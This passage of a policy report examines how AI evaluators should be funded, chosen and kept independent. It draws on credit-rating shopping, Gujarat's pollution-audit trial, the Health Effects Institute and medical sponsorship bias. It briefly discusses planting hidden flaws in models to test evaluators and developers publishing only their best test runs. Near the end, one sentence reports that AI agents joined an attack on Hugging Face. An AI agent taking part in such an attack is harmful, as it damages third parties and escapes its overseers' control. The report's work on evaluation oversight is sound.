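Dividing a fixed budget among companies does not fully solve the problem. In a severe slump, several companies might fail to pay at once, and the survivors would ask the government for relief. The overseer's income would then depend on whether officials defended the approved budget while the industry was losing money. Tax-funded bodies face a similar danger, because a government that hopes for growth from AI may not want to pay for awkward findings about it. The objection is therefore a good reason to reject a fixed-percentage levy, but it does little to support annual appropriations instead.

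A more immediate weakness is that a levy moves control of the money from the legislature, which decides spending each year, to whoever approves the budget. The PCAOB's levy did not prevent the budget cut of January 2026, because the SEC approves the total that companies must pay. The cut happened without any audited company defaulting or any change in the law. An AI statute could limit the supervisor's control by setting a minimum budget for several years, which only the legislature could lower, and by letting the previous year's budget continue if the supervisor failed to approve a new one.

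Wallsten recommends combining several funding sources and protecting each of them. This would suit a testing body better than a levy alone. Suppose UK AISI kept its £60 million from Parliament and raised another £40 million through a levy with the same four payers. If the largest stopped paying, the institute would lose £16 million a year, and a £50 million reserve would cover the loss for more than three years. If the government withdrew its £60 million, the same reserve would last only ten months, so the minimum budget in the statute should cover the government's contribution as well as the companies' fees.

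## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

A secure budget protects a public testing body, but many private evaluators of AI models depend on work from the companies they test. Under an issuer-pays arrangement, the company being assessed chooses and pays its assessor. Kalkar and colleagues report that outside evaluations of frontier models mostly happen when a developer invites or commissions them. Companies in other industries also choose and pay their auditors, and the best-known failure of this arrangement involved the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis.

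### Biased ratings from honest agencies

A credit rating is an agency's grade for the risk that a borrower or security will default, and AAA is the highest grade. During the American housing boom, banks pooled mortgages into securities, paid agencies to rate them, and sold them to investors who relied on the ratings. A bank that could not get an AAA from one agency could try another. When the housing market collapsed, many top-rated securities lost much of their value.

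Ratings could be inflated even if every analyst was honest. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, by Skreta and Veldkamp, presents a model in which each agency produces an unbiased estimate of a security's quality, but the issuer sees several ratings and discloses only the most favourable. Published ratings are then too high on average, because the issuer has selected the errors that help it.

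Suppose a security is worth 100 and three agencies value it independently, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 10. Their estimates average 100, but the highest of the three averages about 108.5. With five agencies, the highest averages about 111.6, so more competition makes the bias worse. If the security is simple and the standard deviation is only 1, the highest of three estimates averages 100.8 and the issuer gains little by shopping. A buyer who knew how many ratings the issuer had collected could correct for the bias, but the issuer has no reason to reveal the number.

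Agencies can also lower their standards to win business, which researchers call catering. In *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) looked for both practices in collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), securities that pool debts and divide them into slices of different risk. If issuers had only been shopping among honest ratings, slices rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P should have been safer than those with one AAA rating. Investors paid more for slices with two ratings, but those slices defaulted more often. The paper also reports that agencies raised ratings above what their own models supported when a competitor used more lenient assumptions, and that later downgrades reflected these adjustments. Other data on CDOs show more downgrades among slices with a single rating, so shopping probably played some part too.

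*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two more studies that connect the bias to business incentives. Griffin and Tang found that an agency's surveillance team, which monitored existing ratings, judged CDOs more accurately than the more business-oriented team that rated them. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. A conflict of interest would produce this pattern, although companies that bring an agency more business may also differ in other ways.

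### The agencies' defence

The agencies' best defence is their earlier record. Skreta and Veldkamp note that issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s, and that until shortly before the crisis upgrades were more common than downgrades. If payment by issuers had always inflated ratings, downgrades should have been more common. They reply that securities had become more complex, which gave issuers a new reason to shop for ratings. Their explanation is plausible, but a theoretical model can't prove that complexity caused the inflation.

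Defenders also argue that an agency needs a reputation for accuracy, because investors will eventually ignore worthless grades. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation works better in a market with few firms, but they take recent American experience as evidence that even very concentrated markets need oversight. An agency also has to weigh its reputation against immediate income. Skreta and Veldkamp quote Tom McGuire, a former chief of Moody's, as saying that banks "pay only if" an agency "delivers the desired rating". In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the agencies that required banks to pay upfront. A bank could no longer withhold the fee after a poor grade, but it could still take its next security elsewhere.

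The defence is more persuasive about who should pay. In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, ratings are less biased when investors commission them, but the market for information could then collapse. Investors would probably wait for someone else to buy a rating and then use it for free. Hospitals or banks that buy AI models would have the same reason to wait for another customer to pay for a test. Charging the developer avoids this problem, and the developer can pay without choosing the evaluator.

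### What an adverse report costs

An evaluator that cares only about money will report honestly if the expected penalty for a misleading report exceeds the business it expects to lose by an adverse one:

$$p \times F > q \times V$$

Here $p$ is the chance that someone detects a misleading report and $F$ is the penalty. $V$ is the value of the client's future business, and $q$ is how much an adverse report raises the chance of losing it.

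Suppose a developer would pay an evaluator $2 million a year for five years, and an adverse report creates a 50 per cent chance of losing the client. Such a report would cost the evaluator an expected $5 million, half of the $10 million total. If hiding adverse findings has a 10 per cent chance of being detected, the penalty must exceed $50 million to outweigh that expected loss.

Few small evaluators could pay that much. A firm worth $20 million can't lose more than that, so the chance of detection would have to exceed 25 per cent. The evaluator may also gain more than $5 million from leniency, because a reputation for it can attract other clients.

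Having a third party assign the evaluator removes most of this stake. The developer can no longer dismiss the evaluator, though it might still persuade the third party to choose someone else next time. If an adverse report creates only a 2 per cent chance of losing the same business, the stake falls to $200,000. At the same 10 per cent chance of detection, any penalty above $2 million is enough to outweigh it.

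Reducing the evaluator's financial stake is especially useful where leniency is hard to detect. If an evaluator stops a test too early, its chance of being punished is close to zero, so even a huge fine has little effect. An evaluator that does not need the developer's business has less reason to stop early, although a fixed fee can still tempt it to save effort.

### The Gujarat trial

The strongest evidence for changing who chooses and pays the evaluator comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit an annual environmental audit. Auditors visited in three seasons, took water and air samples, and reported to the plant and the state's Pollution Control Board.

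The scheme's rules required audit teams to be recertified every two years, barred audit firms from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed auditors to be decertified for a false report. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants that reported a payment paid an average of about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

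Duflo and colleagues worked with the board on a trial in 2009 and 2010. It covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, and a random half of them came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work and a modest profit.
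- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. The median back-check took place ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

The other plants continued to hire their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of these plants without warning, so that the researchers could compare the two systems.

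Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but back-checks showed that 59 per cent exceeded it. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to pass without looking suspicious.

| Measure | Plant chose and paid | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| How far audits overstated compliance, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
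| Audit readings for particles at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings for particles in the same range | 19% | 14% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about four-fifths. Auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit, so the reform did not end misreporting. In 2010, fifteen audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at plants assigned to them under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. The improvement therefore probably did not come just from better auditors joining the trial.

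About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could have been chance. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an accurate report. The board warned of closure or ordered a power cut in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but it seldom used severe sanctions against plants slightly above the limit.

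The estimated effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on reporting because it depends partly on a few plants under the old rules that had extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they give good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

The trial tested all the changes as a package, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but this comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. A plant could bribe its assigned auditor if nobody back-checked the readings. If plants chose their own auditors, an auditor would profit from a reputation for leniency, and without an adequate fee it could not afford to take the measurements.

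Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. According to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of public programmes and supported the trial, the board's leadership approved random assignment, fixed fees and academic rechecks in 2012. The board introduced these changes in January 2015. The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might begin to collude with auditors over a longer period.

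### What carries over to AI

Certification and limits on tenure did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest while plants chose and paid them. Duflo and colleagues believe the same conflict exists in every market for third-party audits, but caution that their results may not hold in other sectors. AI evaluation differs from pollution auditing in ways that make the remedy harder to copy.

In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the first year, and more auditors volunteered for the trial than it needed. Kalkar and colleagues point out that qualified AI evaluators are few and overlap heavily with developers' own staff and contractors. If only three teams can test whether a model helps people build biological weapons, a random draw will probably choose one that the developer already knows, and one of the other two will have to do the back-check. The checking team might go easy on a team that will check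 its work the next year, or be too harsh on a competitor. The engineering colleges that did the back-checks in Gujarat did not have this conflict, because they could not take on the audits they checked.

Many AI tests also lack an agreed right answer. Two teams can measure the same pollutant with the same equipment, but whether a model can break into a network depends on the instructions, tools and time the testers give it, so careful teams may reach different results. A second team could still rerun recorded tests on the same version of the model, which would reveal invented or careless results but not a poor choice of tests. Leading laboratories release a new model about every two months on average, so the developer would have to keep the tested version available.

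The administrator could also give testers problems whose answers it already knows. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by Rahman, in which a supervisor secretly changes something and observes whether the monitor reports it. For AI, the administrator might plant a hidden flaw in a model and send it through the normal process. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a similar exercise for individual evaluators, with simulated cases hidden among their routine work where feasible. Such tests would give some idea of how often evaluators miss a flaw, although a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises in training.

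The accuracy bonus is the hardest part of the trial to reproduce, because it needs a trustworthy second measurement. Paying evaluators for each fault they found would encourage them to exaggerate. Kalkar and colleagues would forbid paying evaluators more for finding more failures, and would also forbid making their pay depend on a favourable result.

A developer might seek a better score without changing evaluator, by repeating a noisy test and publishing only the best result. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) includes this behaviour in a simulation of the market for AI tests, representing public reporting with published scores that can only rise. This assumption is not evidence of how often developers do this, but it suggests that whoever assigns an evaluator should also record every test run.

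Assigning evaluators does not stop companies from refusing to take part. In both years of the trial, roughly 30 per cent of plants submitted no audit, and the new rules did not clearly change that share. Where AI testing is voluntary, a developer that dislikes its assigned evaluator can decline the test.

### A pooled fund for AI evaluations

Kalkar and colleagues have designed a similar system for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private evaluators that a public authority has licensed or designated. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a pool. For a developer with a new model to test, the process would work like this:

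1. A separately governed fund administrator collects the fees. It operates under the body that designates IVOs but takes no part in designation, and neither companies nor IVOs help to govern it.
2. The administrator divides the money among five accounts. These cover core verification, the protected reserve for retests and incidents, shared methods and new entrants, public reporting, and administration and oversight.
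3. IVOs bid for the work by submitting evaluation plans. Each plan states the question, the version of the system, the methods, and the evidence and access the evaluators need.
4. A committee with fixed terms and conflict-of-interest rules checks each bid's technical quality, security, expertise and staffing. It compares prices only among bids that meet the requirements.
5. If several IVOs qualify, the committee uses rotation or competitive selection to spread the work. The developer may object to an IVO that has a documented conflict or lacks a qualification, but cannot choose a replacement.
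6. The administrator pays at agreed milestones, such as the end of data collection, the delivery of evidence that others can inspect, and the final assessment. It does not need to see the findings.

The account for new entrants is especially useful in a small market because it pays for training and reusable methods that could increase the number of qualified evaluators.

Unlike the Gujarat trial, the design gives a committee discretion over assignments, so an evaluator that wants more work has a reason to please the committee instead of the developer. A random draw among all bids that meet the technical standard would leave less room for influence. It would reduce price competition, but the committee could set a maximum price beforehand. The committee would also consider the designation body's reviews of earlier evaluations, so careful work could earn an evaluator more assignments.

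Payment depends on certified evaluators doing the work and either following the approved plan or documenting and justifying any change. This makes it harder to alter a test after seeing disappointing results. But an evaluator who discovers something unexpected may hesitate to pursue it, because changes to scope or budget require review. A small allowance in every contract for unplanned tests would reduce this problem. No one has tried the full design, and several of the bodies it needs do not yet exist.

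### Reviews that a regulator orders

In a simpler arrangement, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, can order a "skilled person" review, in which an independent expert examines part of a firm's business. Kalkar and colleagues explain that either the FCA or the firm appoints the expert, and the firm pays in both cases. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 requires the regulator to nominate or approve the expert.

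An AI regulator with this power could order a review after an incident, or when a developer's own report looked implausible. It would not need a permanent fund, and the developer would pay for the extra work its conduct made necessary. The regulator could also look for an expert in the specific problem.

However, these reviews are better suited to individual concerns than to routine testing before release. The regulator must first notice a problem, and the law would need to say how serious the concern must be. Even a reviewer appointed by the regulator may also want other business from the firm. A consultancy that earns £1 million from a review and hopes for £10 million of later advisory work has a reason to be lenient. Kalkar and colleagues would prevent this by banning IVOs from selling advice or repair work to companies they evaluate.

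Their own proposal adapts the British model to disputed findings. The fund administrator would select one or more IVOs that had no part in the original evaluation and pay them from the protected reserve. The developer would therefore not pay them directly, which matters most when the developer is contesting the first report.

A legislature could combine a pool for regular tests with a power to order extra reviews. Under the developers' current plans for embedded evaluators, by contrast, the companies choose the evaluators themselves.

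### Objections to taking the choice away

Independent assignment costs more than letting companies negotiate their own tests. In Gujarat the fixed fee was almost twice the average price that plants reported paying, and the back-checks cost extra. But the old price was too low to pay for the measurements, so the comparison exaggerates the cost of independence. Proper AI evaluations are also expensive. A sensible law would require assigned evaluators only for systems that could cause serious harm, and Kalkar and colleagues likewise want evaluation to be proportionate to risk.

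Delay may be a more serious problem. If a call for bids, a committee decision and an appeal took three months, a developer could release another model before anyone had tested the first. The administrator could avoid this by assigning evaluators to developers for two or three years, so that a team is ready when each model arrives. Duflo and colleagues think longer assignments may suit complex work, where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. But longer contact may make evaluators more sympathetic to the developer, so the administrator should reassign them at the end of the term even if both sides want to continue.

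Developers can reasonably object that a randomly assigned evaluator may not understand their systems. A team that specialises in hacking could be assigned to test a model's knowledge of biology. Drawing only from evaluators qualified for the task prevents the worst mismatches, and Kalkar and colleagues would allow several organisations to combine their expertise under one accountable leader. Where only one team is qualified, there is no one else to choose, so reruns and planted flaws become more important. Developers could still hire their preferred specialists for additional tests, as long as those did not replace the assigned evaluation.

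The strongest objection is that a fund administrator could be captured as easily as an evaluator and do more damage, because it could steer every important test to lenient teams, while a lenient evaluator spoils only its own reports. Kalkar and colleagues rely on published rules, fixed terms, recusals, annual financial audits and a publicly accountable body that approves the budget. These safeguards help, but the treatment of the PCAOB shows how much influence a supervisor can gain through the budget and appointments.

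Random selection from a qualified pool is a stronger protection, because a minister or developer would gain little by lobbying for a particular evaluator. But it would not stop someone from influencing who qualifies for the pool or which question the administrator asks evaluators to answer.

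## How the research agenda is set

Evaluators who are independent of developers can still miss a danger if nobody asks them to look for it. A public body directs research mainly through grants, its own laboratories, the people who run its programmes, and the conditions it sets for access to computing power or models. These tools work well on university researchers, but most have little effect on the companies that build the most capable systems.

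### Ways to steer research

Governments already fund AI safety research through grants. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation offered $20 million, partly from philanthropists, for research on making machine-learning systems safe. A grant-maker can draw new people into a neglected subject, but only if they want to work on it and already have the equipment they need.

A body with its own laboratory can react faster because it doesn't have to wait for applications. UK AISI's managers can move staff to a new risk within days, but the minister who oversees the laboratory can redirect it just as quickly. ARIA, the British research agency, instead hires programme directors and lets each spend tens of millions of pounds on one idea.

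Governments can also steer research by choosing which projects get computing time. The National Science Foundation started a pilot scheme in 2024 to provide it, and the first call for applications favoured work on safe and trustworthy AI. A body that has obtained a developer's model can similarly choose which outside projects may use it.

Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why these tools have limited reach. Private laboratories now hold the data, computing power and engineers that leading AI research needs, and universities struggle to reproduce or challenge work on proprietary models. They advise universities to concentrate on judging the quality of research and acting as a counterweight to private interests, rather than competing at the frontier. Public grants could pay for this work, but they would not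 change what a developer's own researchers do.

A government can influence frontier research directly only if it controls something a developer wants, such as a public contract, a grid connection or a data centre permit. It could then require the developer to spend a fixed share of its computing power on safety research. Voluntary promises of this kind have a poor record. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team studying how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received that much computing power. A legal condition would need inspectors who could see how the company used its chips, and a definition of safety research narrow enough to exclude ordinary product improvement.

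### The Health Effects Institute

Since 1980, the Health Effects Institute (HEI) in Boston has dealt with sponsors who want to shape its agenda. A 1977 amendment to the Clean Air Act required vehicle makers to test the health effects of their emissions. Greenbaum (2022), in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, recalls that the companies and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) got on badly and produced "dueling, defensive science" that did not advance understanding. Greenbaum was HEI's president, so his account is the institute's own. The head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives agreed to create HEI so that both sides would have findings they could trust.

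The EPA and the motor industry jointly chartered the Health Effects Institute (HEI) and have usually each paid about half of its core budget. EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) lists the agency's grant for 2015 to 2020 as $25 million. According to EPA, HEI's charter is to conduct and evaluate research on vehicle emissions and other pollutants, and to give the results to the public and interested government agencies.

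Both sponsors must agree to the members of HEI's board, none of whom may currently work for a sponsor. The board then appoints the scientific committees without asking the sponsors. A typical study goes through these steps:

1. Every five years HEI writes a research plan. Sponsors and other interested parties comment on the priorities.
2. A Research Committee designs the research, holds an open competition, picks the winning team and oversees its work.
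3. The team writes a full report of every analysis, including those that found no effect. It can also publish in scientific journals.
4. A separate Review Committee, which had nothing to do with the study, examines the report and can demand the underlying data. At least two biostatisticians take part.
5. HEI publishes the report together with the Review Committee's commentary on it.

The second committee matters because the people who commissioned a study chose its team and defended its cost, so they have a stake in its success and may overlook a weak result. Greenbaum (2012), in *Producing Credible Science for Decisions*, writes that committee members cannot be sponsors' employees or have shown "a lack of objectivity" in their field. He also warned Congress against disqualifying good scientists merely because industry or the EPA had once funded them.

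HEI takes no positions on policy. Its board worried that if the institute backed a rule, people would read its later findings as a defence of that position. An AI body that campaigned for or against a pause in development would have the same problem when it next published test results.

### The Six Cities reanalysis

HEI's best-known project began with two studies it had not commissioned. The Harvard Six Cities Study followed 8,111 American adults for 14 to 16 years and found that mortality was 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. A study using American Cancer Society data on 552,138 adults found a difference of 17 per cent. In 1997 the EPA relied partly on these studies to set its first limits on fine particles (less than 2.5 micrometres across).

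Members of Congress and industry attacked the methods, and some demanded that the researchers, who had promised participants confidentiality, release their data. Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* notes that opponents called the work "secret science" and that the findings threatened to be costly for operators of fossil-fuel power plants.

Harvard and the American Cancer Society asked HEI to organise an independent check and agreed to share their data with whichever team it selected. HEI's board appointed an expert panel, which held a competition and chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. An advisory board of scientists and interested parties suggested questions early on, so critics could have their objections tested without controlling the analysis. A special panel of the Review Committee then judged the results.

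The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) reports that Krewski's team audited a sample of the original data and found a few errors, none of which materially changed the results. When the team repeated the original calculation for the Six Cities, it got a relative risk of 1.28, meaning that mortality was 28 per cent higher in the dirtiest city than in the cleanest. The published figure was 1.26. For the larger American Cancer Society study, the team got 1.18 instead of 1.17.

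The team then tried other explanations. Adding facts such as marital status and physical activity made no material difference. Other changes did weaken the link between particles and deaths:

- In the Six Cities data, the link fell substantially when the model included the general decline in particle levels over the years, though it remained statistically significant.
- In the larger study, it shrank when the model included sulphur dioxide, another pollutant, or changes in a city's population.
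- It also shrank when the team allowed for the fact that neighbouring cities tend to resemble one another.

The second committee's panel cautioned that the adjustment for neighbouring cities might have gone too far for fine particles, which spread across whole regions, compared with more local pollutants such as sulphur dioxide. It also noted that no single study of this kind can establish that pollution causes deaths. HEI printed the team's report, the panel's commentary and the original researchers' response in one volume.

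The vehicle makers and the EPA had both helped pay for the report, and each could find something inconvenient in it. The report confirmed the studies behind a regulation that was costly for the vehicle makers, but it also gave the EPA evidence that other pollutants might cause some of the harm attributed to fine particles. Publishing both findings is better evidence of HEI's independence than its description of its own rules, because a captured institute would have had reason to drop or soften one of them.

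### What critics still held against it

The reanalysis did not end the dispute. Ten years later, *The EPA's Fine Particulate Matter (PM2.5) Standards, Lung Disease, and Mortality* (Arnett 2010), published by the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, still argued that the two studies showed only a weak association and that the standards had brought no health benefit. HEI had confirmed the size of the association but could not settle how large a risk must be before a government should regulate it.

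*The EPA's Secret Science*, a Fox News opinion column, criticized the data themselves. The American Cancer Society had sent 70,000 volunteers to question their friends, relatives and neighbours, and the column objected that nobody had verified the answers. It also cited the odd result that people who exercised heavily died at the same rate as people who did not exercise. The criticism is fair, and it applies to any reanalysis. Krewski's team could check whether the original researchers had handled the answers correctly, but it could not redo the 1982 survey with better questions.

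HEI also had less authority among companies that did not fund it. *Critique of Health Effects Institute Special Report 19* (McClellan, 2016) disputed HEI's assessment of studies on diesel exhaust and lung cancer. McClellan was advising a trade association for industrial minerals, an industry that uses diesel engines but was not a founding sponsor of HEI. An AI institute funded by developers and a ministry might likewise persuade its sponsors but still face attacks from companies that only buy the developers' models.

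A milder complaint was about the relevance of the institute's work. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a review by the audit office of Congress, found that EPA and industry officials considered the work credible. The EPA rated at least 44 per cent of the institute's work highly relevant to its needs, and the review called for more open dialogue between them. Some loss of relevance is to be expected when independent scientists choose the projects, although the sponsor's view of what is relevant isn't the only one that matters.

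The separation also leaves sponsors free to choose which programme to fund. HEI has a second programme on oil and gas, and HEI Energy's *Sponsors* lists the EPA, ExxonMobil, ConocoPhillips, Halliburton and a private foundation as funders. According to the Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), income from EPA grants for the main air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in the year to June 2025, while income from the agency's energy contracts rose from $2.4 million to $5.1 million. Industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million. The accounts give no reason for the change, which could reflect the timing of projects. But a sponsor could move its funding in this way to shift an institute's attention from one subject to another without interfering in any study.

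HEI's design would be harder to copy in AI because it relied on distrust between its two main sponsors, the EPA and the vehicle makers. The vehicle makers would have objected if the EPA had pressed for an alarming result, and the EPA would have objected if they had pressed for a reassuring one. A government that hopes for economic growth from AI may want the same reassuring answers as the developers. Joint funding would then do little to protect the institute's independence, and a third party with different interests, perhaps insurers or large hospitals, would need to approve its board. The vehicle makers also joined HEI under a legal duty to study their emissions. AI developers without a similar duty could withdraw.

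### When member companies help set the agenda

SEMATECH, an American research consortium for computer chips, gave companies the role in setting the research agenda that HEI denies them. Fourteen chipmakers, including Intel and IBM, founded it in 1987 when they were losing ground to Japanese competitors. The Defense Department contributed about $100 million a year, and the members roughly matched that. Each member paid 1 per cent of its chip revenue, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Representatives of the members governed the consortium, and the members lent it many of its engineers.

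The members had planned to develop manufacturing processes together, but they were reluctant to show competitors their best methods. They soon moved most of the effort to improving the machines they all bought from outside suppliers. They all needed better machines and could work on them together without revealing much. As a result, the research followed the interests the members shared, which were narrower than the public's.

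Companies inside and outside the consortium complained about its agenda. LSI Logic and Micron left in 1992, unhappy with the turn towards equipment suppliers. T. J. Rodgers, who ran the smaller chipmaker Cypress Semiconductor, objected that public money was helping his larger competitors and that suppliers had to serve members first. In the early 1990s, campaigners who were worried about toxic chemicals in chip factories persuaded Congress to reserve about $10 million of the consortium's public money for cleaner processes. Congress could do this because it was paying half the consortium's costs.

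The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in 1996 that SEMATECH led its members to cut their total research spending by roughly $300 million. They took this as a sign that members had stopped duplicating one another's work. That is a success for a consortium meant to make an industry efficient, but some duplication is useful in safety research because two teams that test the same claim separately may catch each other's mistakes.

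A consortium of this kind could work for AI problems where developers and the public want the same thing, such as preventing model theft. It would be a poor way to choose tests that might delay a member's product, because members would prefer research on problems they shared and were willing to discuss.

### Three public programmes for AI safety

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has a £59 million budget. Its founding director, David Dalrymple, wanted to build AI systems with mathematical guarantees. In his plan, researchers build a precise model of part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and state which outcomes are unacceptable. An AI system proposes an action and a proof that the action will keep the risk below a chosen limit. A simpler program checks the proof before anyone carries out the action.

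The programme's topic came from Dalrymple. An ARIA director publishes a thesis, invites comments, and gets the agency's approval for the budget. The director then has wide discretion over which teams to fund and can stop projects or move money as the work develops. The original plan reserved £18 million for a single new organisation to do the machine-learning part. A committee of reviewers would probably have divided that money among several organisations.

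This arrangement lets the state support an idea that most experts doubt. Many doubt this one because a proof is only as good as the model of the world it assumes, and nobody knows how to model a city or a human body precisely enough. The arrangement also makes the agenda depend on one person's judgement. ARIA reduces that risk by running many programmes under different directors, but only a few of the programmes concern AI safety.

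In July 2025, UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for alignment research. It offered outside researchers grants of £50,000 to £1 million and computing time from Amazon's cloud business. The first backers included Anthropic, Canada's AI safety institute and several philanthropies. In February 2026, the British government announced that OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, the fund had grown to £27 million, and the first round would support 60 projects.

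The institute's staff wrote the list of research questions, which draws on fields such as complexity theory, economics and cognitive science. They run the competition with advice from outside experts. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and said the money would fund more of the projects the institute had already vetted and would not influence the selection. If OpenAI keeps to this, it has less say than HEI's sponsors, who must approve its board.

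A company's assurance is weaker than a rule that binds every funder. The expert advisers named at the launch included Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who had joined OpenAI's board in 2024, before the company became a funder. HEI bars sponsors' employees from its board and committees, and a similar rule for the Alignment Project should also cover directors. The agreements with co-funders should also state whether a company can read applications or unpublished results, because an early look at sixty research proposals would be valuable to a developer even if it could not veto any of them.

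Developers want better alignment because customers prefer models that follow instructions, so their interests overlap with the public's more on the project's questions than in testing. Company money is therefore less dangerous here, but the companies would probably have paid for some of this research anyway. Questions that could only embarrass them still need a public funder.

Canada divides control of the agenda between researchers and the government. Researchers at CIFAR, a research charity that Canadian governments have long supported, propose and lead their own projects, while the National Research Council, a government agency, works on the government's priorities. The government announced the AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, and assigned C$27 million of this to the CIFAR programme. Two academics lead that programme, the legal scholar Catherine Régis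 and the computer scientist Nicolas Papernot.

CIFAR's early grants were small, at about C$100,000 each for one-year projects and C$700,000 each for two networks. One network studies fake evidence in courts, and the other studies AI systems that handle some dialects badly. Neither subject would have been a priority for a government interested mainly in hacking and weapons. The Canadian programme has some freedom to choose its questions, but grants of this size will not pay for experiments on the largest models.

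| Programme | Who chooses topics | Who picks projects | What funders can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEI | Its board and committees, after consultation | Research Committee | Agree to board members and comment on priorities |
| SEMATECH | Member companies | Its managers and members' engineers | Govern it, if they are members |
| Safeguarded AI | Programme director | Programme director | ARIA approves the budget |
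| Alignment Project | UK AISI | UK AISI, with expert advice | OpenAI says it has no influence on selection |
| CIFAR programme | Academic directors and applicants | CIFAR | Government sets the budget and runs its own projects separately |

Only HEI has a standing committee that reviews every finished study. The AI programmes mostly leave this to journals and conferences, which tend to favour striking positive results, so a failed proof or a safety technique that makes no difference may never be published. A small review committee for the Alignment Project could publish a commentary on each completed grant at little cost.

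### Evidence that sponsors influence research

The best evidence on sponsorship comes from medicine. The National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023) summarises a workshop where speakers described how a funder can bias a study's results, analysis and reporting, and the availability of its data. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, measured some of these effects by combining 75 papers that each compared drug or medical device studies sponsored by manufacturers with those with other funding.

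Studies sponsored by manufacturers were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to report that the product worked. If 50 out of 100 independent studies reported that the product worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, and their conclusions agreed less often with their results.

The sponsored studies were no worse on most standard measures of method, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who received which drug. The bias therefore probably entered through choices that these measures don't cover. A company can compare its drug with a weak dose of a competitor's, pick the outcome on which its drug does best, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Part of the difference in results might not reflect bias,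 since companies prefer to pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work.

Stephan Heres and colleagues (2006) found that 90 per cent of company-sponsored trials comparing newer antipsychotic drugs directly favoured the sponsor's drug overall. Different sponsors thus got contradictory rankings of the same drugs. Each trial could be competently run and still mislead doctors, because the sponsor had influenced what the researchers compared.

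Sponsors also influence which subjects get studied. Alice Fabbri and colleagues (2018) reviewed 36 papers on this in medicine, nutrition and other fields. Those that compared topics by funder showed that industry favoured research on things it could sell. Seven papers used companies' internal documents and described deliberate efforts to shift whole fields towards questions that supported the companies' legal and political positions.

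There is less research on AI, but it suggests the same pattern. Oscar Delaney and colleagues (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found few or no papers on three subjects that companies might continue to neglect: interactions among many AI systems, designing systems to be safe from the start, and deliberately building small misaligned models to study. Companies have since published more on small misaligned models, so a gap in corporate research can close without public money. The gap on interactions among AI systems looks more serious after hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

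*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss et al., 2025) compared 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five large AI companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. They paid less attention to problems that arise after release, including errors in medicine and finance, addictive features and misuse of copyrighted work. A clear finding on any of these subjects could help a plaintiff in court.

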